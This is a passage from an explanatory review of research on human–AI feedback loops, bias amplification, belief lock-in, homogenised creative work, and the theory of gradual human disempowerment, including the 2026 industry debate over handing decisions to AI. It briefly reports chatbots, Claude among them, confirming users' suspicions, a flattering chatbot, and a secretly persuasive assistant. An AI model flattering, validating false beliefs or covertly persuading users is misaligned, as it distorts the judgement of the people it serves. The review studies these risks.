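The fourth step of the worry is that individual effects add up across a population. These effects could also grow if people and AI systems learn from each other's mistakes. In one set of experiments, a small human bias grew as it passed from people to an AI and back, but the researchers followed only one round. In mathematical models, repeated rounds can leave a whole population stuck on a false belief, but this result depends on unconfirmed assumptions. There is firmer evidence that people who get ideas from the same AI produce more similar work.

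### How the loop works

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes how a feedback loop between people and AI would work. AI companies train their systems on what people write and choose. The systems pick up people's tendencies and may exaggerate some of them. People who use the systems absorb part of the exaggeration, and what they then write helps train the next system. For example, if residents' letters slightly overstate the flood risk from new homes, a chatbot trained on those letters might overstate it more, and residents who consult the chatbot would then write more alarming letters.

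This differs from model collapse, in which AI systems get worse because companies repeatedly train them on AI-generated text. Companies can limit model collapse by filtering it out or keeping older human writing. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that filtering would not stop the loop they describe, because a person may write every word herself after a chatbot has changed her mind. They add that researchers have not yet studied the complete loop, in which people's increasingly similar output trains the next system.

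### Sad faces and a biased AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the first part of the loop in experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

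The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classed 65% of new sets as more sad. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

Another 50 people judged faces alone and then alongside the biased AI. With the AI, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. Their initial answers gradually became more biased, from 51% "more sad" in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's, so they were not simply copying its response to the same faces.

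For comparison, the researchers ran a chain of only people. A second group saw the first group's answers before judging new faces, and a third group then worked with the second group's answers.

| Share of sets judged "more sad" | Chain with an AI | Chain of people |
|---|---|---|
| First group (the same people in both chains) | 53% | 53% |
| AI or people who learned from the first group | 65% | 55% |
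| Final group, judging alone | 50% | 51% |
| Final group, average while seeing the others' answers | 56% | 51% |

The bias did not grow significantly in the human chain. Part of the difference came from what people believed about their partner. When the researchers told people that the AI was another person, its influence shrank, and the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55% in the last block. When they told people that human answers came from an AI, the share also reached 55%, although it had not grown significantly when people knew the answers came from humans.

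The network exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. If their answers had nothing to do with the faces but were "more sad" 53% of the time, the best way to predict them would be to say "more sad" every time. When the researchers trained the network on random answers with this bias, it answered "more sad" every time. When they added the same bias to otherwise correct answers, the network's bias stayed at three points. An AI trained this way will therefore exaggerate a bias most when people's judgements are least reliable.

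### When a bias grows and when it fades

Over repeated rounds, a bias grows only if the AI magnifies it by more than it shrinks when people absorb only part of it. In the faces experiment, the AI turned a three-point bias into a 15-point one, and the final group absorbed about six points on average. One round therefore roughly doubled the bias. A second AI trained on that group's answers might have been more biased still, but Glickman and Sharot did not train one or test whether people stayed biased after the experiment.

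People absorbed much less in another of the experiments, where 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by about 25 points, but people's own estimates rose by only two points, or 8% of the algorithm's bias. If an AI magnified people's bias fivefold and they absorbed 8% of the result, each round would leave 40% of the previous bias, and it would soon disappear. People in a longer follow-up absorbed about a fifth, which would keep the bias steady. These calculations combine different tasks, so they can't predict what would happen with a real chatbot.

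The same experiment showed that an accurate AI can improve people's judgement. After people worked with an algorithm that was always right, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and it fell by 3.6 points in a follow-up. They gave these estimates before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they had learned something from working with it. But people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, when the two had influenced them about equally.

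Glickman and Sharot also tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing these images, people became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six faces was probably a financial manager (from 32% to 38%). People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

A feedback loop can also form within one conversation. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model play a chatbot and a user with some degree of paranoia. Over 300 simulated conversations, each one's paranoia increased the other's. This resembles the real conversations in which Claude confirmed users' suspicions and the story became more extreme, but simulated users can't show how often real people would come to believe such a story.

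### The condition for lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which a population's beliefs have converged and are no longer corrected. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number, such as how many times a century a meadow will flood. Each person keeps taking imprecise measurements. At every step, the AI combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result, which each person combines with their own measurements.

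The outcome depends on how much they trust each other. The weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence is λ₁, and the weight that each person gives to the AI's is λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as strong. The population locks in to a false belief if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Lock-in occurs when the number of people, multiplied by the AI's trust in each of them and by their trust in the AI, is greater than one.

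The cause is double-counting. The AI's answer already includes each person's estimate, but people treat it as independent evidence for that estimate. They become more confident, the AI learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, each unit of confidence grows to 1.21 units after one round trip and to about 45 after 20. Confidence from real measurements grows much more slowly, so new evidence soon has almost no effect. With both weights at 0.09, each unit shrinks to 0.81 after one round trip, and the population eventually reaches the truth.

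With 100 people, the condition requires very little trust, and with the hundreds of millions who use chatbots, it would seem to require almost none. But Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. And if the AI averages people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ becomes 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1 for any number of people, so people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

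The model also counts any belief that isn't exactly right as false, even if everyone settles on 9.9 floods a century when the true answer is ten. People in the model make independent errors, so the average of 100 early measurements would typically be off by only about a tenth as much as a single measurement. Lock-in would do more damage if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction and better evidence arrived after they had stopped updating their beliefs.

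The model also assumes that people never talk to one another. Talking with neighbours could help people correct the AI, unless AI also shapes those conversations. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies the case where a biased AI mediates the messages people exchange and its bias grows as they form opinions together.

### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the process, using 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to represent people. Each copy held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy acted as an authority that could see everyone's opinions. The simulated people repeatedly consulted it and updated their opinions. On all four questions tested, their opinions converged near one end of the range.

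The instructions made this outcome more likely. They described the authority as an expert, set how much the simulated people should trust it, and limited each opinion to fewer than ten words. They also told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which discouraged them from settling in the middle. No new evidence arrived during the simulation. Language models may also be easier to sway than people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compared the two directly and found that people changed their beliefs less.

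Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, used a simpler simulation that included only human cognition, data quality and the AI's capability. As reliance on AI increased, the simulated system tipped into a state with little diversity. Researchers can use such simulations to see which assumptions lead to collapse, but not to establish whether those assumptions describe real people.

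### Did new versions of GPT narrow what people wrote?

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They used AI to extract the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their diversity score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

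Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users, as would be expected if people and AI were narrowing each other's ideas, but it rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also expected each new version, trained on more recent human data, to speed up the loss of diversity. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. The abstract calls these downturns "sudden but sustained drops", but the test looked for a change in the trend's slope, not a sudden fall in diversity. At one of the three version changes, four of the six diversity measures showed no significant downturn.

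If the trend in message diversity bends on the day of an update, a gradual cause, such as a slow change in the public's interests, is less likely. But the timing doesn't show how much of the bend is due to newer training data rather than other changes in the update. A new version might write better stories and draw more people to the site for them, or refuse more questions about religion until users stop asking them. Either change could make messages less diverse without altering what anyone believed.

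Changes in who used the service could have a similar effect. The site gained and lost users throughout the year, and some people used it as free software for their own products. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use of this sort. They also followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for each person's identity, language, conversation length and other factors. In this analysis, diversity fell on all six measures after updates, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main one (p = 0.07). So a changing mix of users probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but the evidence that individuals narrowed their ideas is weak.

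Even if the range of subjects really did narrow, that would not show that people were coming to agree, because a thousand people who ask about abortion may hold opposing views on it. The data also do not show that the new versions had learned from these users' messages, which the feedback explanation requires. Qiu and colleagues say they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops", and suggest that AI companies test the effect with randomised experiments. A company could randomly give some users an update trained on recent conversations and others a similar update trained without those conversations.

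### Better work that is more alike

Experiments provide stronger evidence that using the same AI makes people's work more similar. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative. But those stories were more similar to each other. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from using the AI while readers get a narrower range of stories.

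The loss of diversity seems to depend on how many people use the same AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that AI help improved people's individual work and reduced their effort, but that collective diversity declined as more people adopted the same agent.

AI's effect on diversity also depends on what people ask it to do. In an experiment in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote creative metaphors. Their metaphors became less diverse as a group when the AI supplied the ideas, but not when it only refined ideas people already had. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that the loss of diversity depends on the stage of the creative process at which people use AI.

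Some comparisons overstate the loss of diversity for most users. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much diversity as essays by GPT-4. The studies compared human essays with essays written entirely by AI, but many people use AI for only part of an essay.

Similar stories are not necessarily worse, and people may agree more because they have learned the same facts. Similarity becomes a problem for judgement when people also make the same mistakes.

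### Why shared mistakes are harder to correct

Suppose 1,000 people each judge whether a planning document supports a claim about flooding. If they judge independently and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 of them will typically be wrong, and a majority vote will almost certainly give the right answer.

Now suppose all 1,000 follow one AI system that is wrong 5% of the time. Each person makes half as many mistakes as before, but everyone makes the same ones.

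| Over 100 questions | 1,000 independent judges | 1,000 people following one system |
|---|---|---|
| Individual wrong answers | About 10,000 | About 5,000 |
| Questions on which most people are wrong | Almost certainly none | About 5 |
| People who disagree when the majority is wrong | Does not arise | None |

The better arrangement depends on how people use the answers. If each person decides for herself, such as whether to insure her house, following the system is better because it halves her risk of error. If a council relies on the balance of opinion, or on someone pointing out a mistake, the independent judges are better. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite earlier theoretical work showing that sharing one algorithm can leave society worse off even when it makes every individual decision more accurate.

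A few people who judge independently can make a system's errors much easier to notice. If 900 people follow the system and 100 still judge for themselves, about ten people will disagree with the system when it is right and about 90 when it is wrong. The majority will still be wrong on 5% of questions, but a careful council officer would notice the unusual number of objections and could look at the document again.

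The independent judges in the example do better than real people would. Neighbours often read the same newspaper and believed the same rumours before chatbots existed, so their errors were already correlated. An AI worsens this only if it makes people's errors more alike than the sources it replaces did.

### What works against convergence

Competition between AI systems can reduce shared errors. If the 1,000 people were divided equally among five systems that each made independent mistakes on 5% of questions, a majority of people would be wrong on only about one question in 860. Real systems are unlikely to be that independent, because companies train them on much of the same material. The three assistants in Röttger's study, for example, tended to distort people's opinions in the same direction.

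Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among one, two, four or 16 small language models, then repeatedly retrained the models on their pooled output. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted human-written text. A single model did best at first because it had the most training data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of four had the best average performance over ten rounds. The group of 16 started poorly because each model had little training data, but it improved over time. The experiment included no people, so it is evidence about model collapse and only indirectly about human beliefs.

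How broadly and how quickly a system learns from the public also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts and an AI trained on everyone's opinions. It measures how far their final consensus is from the average of the information they started with. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data bring people closer to that average across a wide range of social networks when the AI updates slowly, but virtually none do when it updates too quickly, because it keeps learning from opinions it has just influenced. Helping across such a wide range is a demanding test, and a fast-updating AI that fails it could still help in many particular networks.

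In the same model, specialised local systems improved learning on every topic compared with having none. Replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one topic. The specialised systems did well partly because each learned from people with first-hand information about its subject. For the meadow, this might mean a tool trained on the knowledge of local flood engineers and residents, though a company may find it cheaper to sell one chatbot everywhere.

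Outside information can also break the loop, because flood measurements, laboratory results and election counts do not change when a chatbot predicts them. In Hodel and West's experiment, replacing 10% of the AI-generated training text with original human text in each round slowed the models' decline, although having several models helped more. People could also use AI to find new evidence that their neighbours and newspapers missed.

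But AI may reduce the supply of such information. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) assesses a separate model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which people who work something out for themselves also add to public knowledge. If AI gives them the answer, they may stop contributing, so a more accurate AI can eventually leave everyone worse off. Kallel cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, but concludes that collapse is not inevitable.

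People can also use AI to explore ideas they would not have found alone. This may be why the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts rose among WildChat's GPT-3.5 users. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI better balanced creativity and diversity. But exploration usually takes some deliberate effort. A resident who asks only for reasons to oppose the new homes will get much the same list as her neighbours.

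CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* warns that personalised answers could fragment people's shared picture of reality, the opposite of convergence. Errors would then be less correlated, since two neighbours might hear different things about the same flood assessment. But the errors could be harder to correct, because the neighbours would first have to agree on what the assessment says.

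## The theory that institutions drift from human welfare

The last of the five steps is that institutions come to serve proxy objectives, the measurable targets that stand in for what people want. There is less direct evidence for this step than for the others, and the case for it is mostly theoretical. The best-known version argues that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them, and that AI could remove much of that need. Some historical evidence supports this idea, but nobody has observed the outcome it predicts. The drift could also happen even if people think as clearly as ever.

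### Why institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their own societies without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six parts:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people's work and thought.
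3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so drift in one can speed up drift in the others.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes.

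In the US, pay for work has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People can buy coffee, for example, because they earn money by working, and farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it to earn money too. If AI does most of the work, much less of that money will go to workers. Unless people get an income some other way, companies will have less reason to make things for them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other work, but AI may be able to do the new jobs as well.

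States depend on people for taxes, and for soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Suppose a government could save money by closing schools, but doing so would lower its citizens' earnings by 10%. If taxes on earnings supply 80% of its revenue, it would lose about 8% of that revenue. If they supply only 10%, it would lose about 1%. Citizens suffer equally in both cases, but the government has much less reason to care in the second. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

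Culture has depended on people's attention, so an ideology that ruined its followers' communities tended to die out with them, which limited its harm. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. One small example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models later behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting.

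Drift in one area can undermine remedies in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they then rely for that income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of that profit lobbying for looser rules, as the tobacco industry did for decades to protect its sales.

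Institutions can drift from human welfare without anyone wanting them to. A company that insists on slow human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Expectations can also speed up the change, because a company that expects AI to soon take over a job has little reason to train people for it.

### Which parts evidence can test

It is hard to tell from history how far institutions have served people because they needed them. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers did invest in schools and extend political rights, but their countries also had unions, reformers and new ideas about equality, which may also have led to these changes. It is similarly hard to separate causes in the comparison with oil states. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a country's existing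 institutions matter as well as its source of income.

Whether AI is replacing people is easier to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of laws. The 60% share they cite shows how much the economy has relied on workers, but because it was stable, it gave no sign of mass replacement when they wrote.

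The claim that institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed is a prediction about conditions that do not yet exist, so researchers can test it only by analogy. The claim that the change would be permanent is even more speculative. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a related tail risk, an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. He thinks AI might instead create abundance and unprecedented freedom.

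Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can delegate decisions without losing control of them. They may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. In the planning example, we could check whether officers can overrule the AI's summary, whether they could go back to reading letters themselves, and whether voters can remove the councillors who bought the system. In Greater Cambridge, the respondents who opted out of AI summaries helped to keep the older method in use.

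### A council that follows its score

Every large institution needs measures, and using one as a proxy for what people want becomes harmful only when the two stop rising and falling together. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who warned in 2019 that machine learning would increase our ability to "get what we can measure". They add that institutions could drift from human welfare even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly.

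In this hypothetical example, the council has two possible policies for handling thousands of letters about the meadow. With assisted reading, AI sorts the letters and officers read a sample of the originals. With summaries only, residents fill in a form with fixed topics, AI summarises the answers, and nobody reads the answers themselves. The council's software scores each policy on hours saved and comments processed. These scores are invented, as are the welfare scores, which a real council would not have.

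| Policy | Measured score (0–10) | Residents' welfare (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted reading | 7 | 6 |
| Summaries only | 8 | 3 |

Welfare is lower under the second policy because useful information doesn't reach the council. For example, a resident knows that a drain beside the meadow blocks every winter, but the form has no box for it, so the council approves homes that flood.

The effect on residents depends on how strongly the council selects for its measure. We can model this with the e^(βr) formula that Shapira and colleagues use for approval training, where r is the council's measured score and β is the strength of selection.

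| Strength of selection (β) | Chance of choosing summaries only | Average measured score | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (picks at random) | 50% | 7.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 7.73 | 3.81 |
| 3 | 95% | 7.95 | 3.14 |

As selection gets stronger, the measured score rises and residents do worse. AI can strengthen selection because software can try hundreds of forms and keep whichever scores best, while a manager might compare two procedures in a year.

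Following the score can help residents at first. If the council used to read every letter by hand, with a measured score of 2 and a welfare score of 5, switching to assisted reading would raise both. The harm comes later, once the council has made the easy improvements and the remaining ways to raise the measured score make residents worse off.

Staff who look only at the score see it rising and have no reason to object. Finding the problem requires someone to compare the summaries with what residents know. Suppose one summary in 20 omits a point that residents raised. An officer who checks 50 summaries has a 92% chance of finding at least one omission. If she checks only five, the chance falls to 23%. If she checks 50 but recognises only half the omissions she comes across, it is 72%. In this example, checking a tenth as many summaries reduces her chance of finding an omission more than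 losing half her ability to recognise one.

The auditor's findings also have to affect the decision. If her report takes two points off the score for summaries only, lowering it to 6, then at β = 3 the council chooses assisted reading 95% of the time, and the same strong selection now benefits residents. The auditor need not work for the council, since a journalist, a court or a well-informed neighbour could expose the same fault.

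### How an institution could lose its own judgement

Kulveit's argument is mainly about AI that can replace people across most of the economy. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that current systems are already "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the free press. They also explain what goes wrong inside an organisation, including loss of skill.

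Experienced employees normally pass on what they know to their successors. If AI does the job, nobody practises it and there is less to pass on. A junior planner who reads thousands of letters from residents learns what they notice about their town, and may need that knowledge 20 years later when she runs the department.

Automation can also hide choices that people would otherwise debate. If an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to cover, a patient may learn that her costs have gone up but not why. And an automated system won't refuse an order on moral grounds. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a false alarm. They also argue that people who deal mostly with AI get less practice at disagreeing with colleagues and working with them anyway.

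Their conclusion goes further than their evidence supports. To argue that people lose skills, they rely partly on Lee and colleagues' survey, which did not test whether any skill had declined. They also claim that AI rarely generates truly original ideas, which looks outdated given the recent breakthroughs in mathematics that Mills (2026) mentions in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*.

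Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge that many institutions were already slow and fragile, and that other scholars have proposed safeguards. One proposal would allow AI in a bureaucracy only where people remain clearly accountable and staff can verify that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey reply that pressure to save time and money will wear such safeguards down. This prediction is plausible, but some organisations may keep their safeguards.

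Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how an institution might lose the ability to correct itself. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow problems, and Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to make it worse. For instance, a council might keep taking its drainage engineer off flood planning to answer the latest online row about parking. Eventually she leaves, and nobody left can judge a flood assessment. The council's AI keeps applying priorities set years earlier, and no one has the expertise to revise them.

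In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if institutions adopt safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. These estimates come from the model's assumptions, not from the record of any real institution. Sahoo recommends prevention budgets that cannot be diverted to crises, and a requirement that people deliberate over certain major decisions even if AI would be faster.

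*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026), a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of Sahoo's model but questions whether civilisation was still organised around human flourishing before AI arrived. If it wasn't, AI may be speeding up an older problem. It would then be fairer to compare an AI-assisted council with a real council that has a backlog of unread letters than with an ideal one.

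### Votes, property, courts and competition

People would not lose their legal rights just because they lost their jobs. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote. Anyone who owned shares in AI companies, directly or through a pension fund, would receive some of the income that used to go to workers. Courts can order a government to obey the law even if the government does not need the person who brought the case. If these protections hold, people could live well in an economy that needs few workers.

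Kulveit and colleagues reply that rights can survive on paper but lose their force. Elected politicians might come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Property may not protect people's influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

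Neither side's example settles the matter. The aristocrats lost power to other people, and many stayed rich. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so their case doesn't show that votes would protect people if hardly anyone's work were needed.

People could also lose influence and still become better off. If an economy grew tenfold while people's share of spending fell from 70% to 20%, their spending would nearly triple. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and consider it an enormous loss because people could no longer decide what most of the economy was for. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might accept it, but would not accept absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable.

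Competition can also protect people, because companies want to keep their customers and parties want to win elections. When Velez and colleagues studied a secretly persuasive assistant, for instance, its users became less willing to keep using it. AI could also make good service cheaper, so that a council might answer every letter individually.

But competition discourages only the faults that people notice. In the flattery experiments, people preferred the chatbot that took their side, even though it left them less willing to make amends. Competition also rewards serving whoever has money, so it would benefit ordinary people less if their share of spending fell. Whether competition helps or harms them therefore depends on how much they can spend and how well they can judge what they are getting.

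### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive. He argues that they describe feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters demanded rules to protect them from AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

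Jedlička also doubts that the drift would be the same everywhere, because the US, the European Union and China have very different institutions. Another reason to expect resistance is psychological reactance, people's tendency to try to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking away.

He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI causes enough upheaval to change how people develop or govern it. A warning about disempowerment could then turn out to be wrong because it persuaded people to prevent disempowerment.

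Kulveit and colleagues consider whether the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check, and they propose measures such as taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight. They also believe that people can still intervene, so the charge that they ignore resistance is only partly fair. But a forecast needs to cover who would fight for these measures and when they would win, and Kulveit and colleagues mostly leave this out.

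Jedlička's alternative has a similar gap, since he does not specify when resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and he accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. A country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Jedlička's critique is a good reason to doubt a single smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people would regain control in time.

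### Does the theory need people to think worse?

Kulveit's core argument depends on incentives and the replacement of people, so it could hold even if nobody's judgement declined. In a hypothetical town, every resident can read a flood assessment expertly, but the council gets its revenue from automated businesses and employs no residents. The residents may see exactly what is going wrong and still have little economic leverage. They might even vote for policies they dislike, because refusing would lose the town investment to its neighbours.

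Conversely, people who check very little may still live reasonably well if employers need them healthy and governments need their taxes.

| | Institutions need people | Institutions no longer need people |
|---|---|---|
| People check carefully | They have economic leverage and can use their votes well | They must rely on votes, courts and protest |
| People rarely check | They have economic leverage but miss many errors | They have little leverage and may not notice the loss |

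Replacing people with AI could therefore weaken the pressure on institutions to serve them by itself, but people would still be able to vote. As their economic leverage shrinks, more depends on how well they use their remaining political power, which requires them to notice problems and judge proposed solutions. Weaker critical thinking would make the drift harder to stop, though the drift could begin without it.

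The other two accounts depend more on people losing skills. Hartzog and Silbey treat this loss as one of several mechanisms, but Sahoo's theory requires it, because people who kept their expertise could still challenge the AI's decisions. Evidence against deskilling, such as the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, therefore counts against Sahoo's theory more than Kulveit's. Records of situational disempowerment in chats don't test either theory directly, since they concern individual beliefs and choices.

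### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that nobody chooses. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should deliberately give up some control. On 25 November, Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should.

Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars. They say that once the statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

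Other executives objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had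 not addressed his previous remarks on the subject.

He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). All these companies sell systems that automate more and more work, and Anthropic had just gone public, so everyone involved had a commercial reason to sound reassuring.

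The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but hard to apply. Summarising letters is a task, yet the summary affects which objections councillors hear about and so what they decide. A council could automate a hundred such tasks without voting to let AI govern. The comparison with cars is also limited. Crash statistics are a fairly good measure of success because almost everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better. Planning has no similar measure of how much a meadow should matter compared with 200 homes, so a system that seems to make better planning decisions may only be scoring better on a proxy.

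Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry already expect AI to take increasing control of governments and companies, which he calls a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The belief could help bring about a handover, since people who think they can't prevent one have little reason to try. But the public argument is also an early sign of the resistance that Jedlička expects. According to Mills, some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed a growing backlash against AI.

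## Cases of institutions run to suit automated systems

Institutions have already harmed people by following an automated measure, sometimes for years after the fault became public. The clearest cases are welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, which involved simple rules and risk scores, not modern AI. In newer uses such as hiring, web search and prescribing, researchers have found mostly modest distortions or have not yet measured how the distortions affect people.

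### Feeds that rank by engagement

Social media companies can't directly observe what is good for their users, so they rank posts by a proxy, engagement, such as replies, reposts and time spent looking. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

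In February 2023, researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users: the first ten that the engagement algorithm had picked, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order.

| Posts picked by the algorithm, compared with the newest posts | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
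| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Most of these differences are small by Cohen's convention. But Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking kept people on the site longer, so a company that measured only time spent would have missed users' dissatisfaction with the political posts.

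Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's posts by what the user had said they wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out posts by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. What people say they want is also a proxy, and following it could mean they hear less from people who disagree with them. With only about 20 posts per user, the researchers could not test whether people would welcome more civil posts from their opponents.

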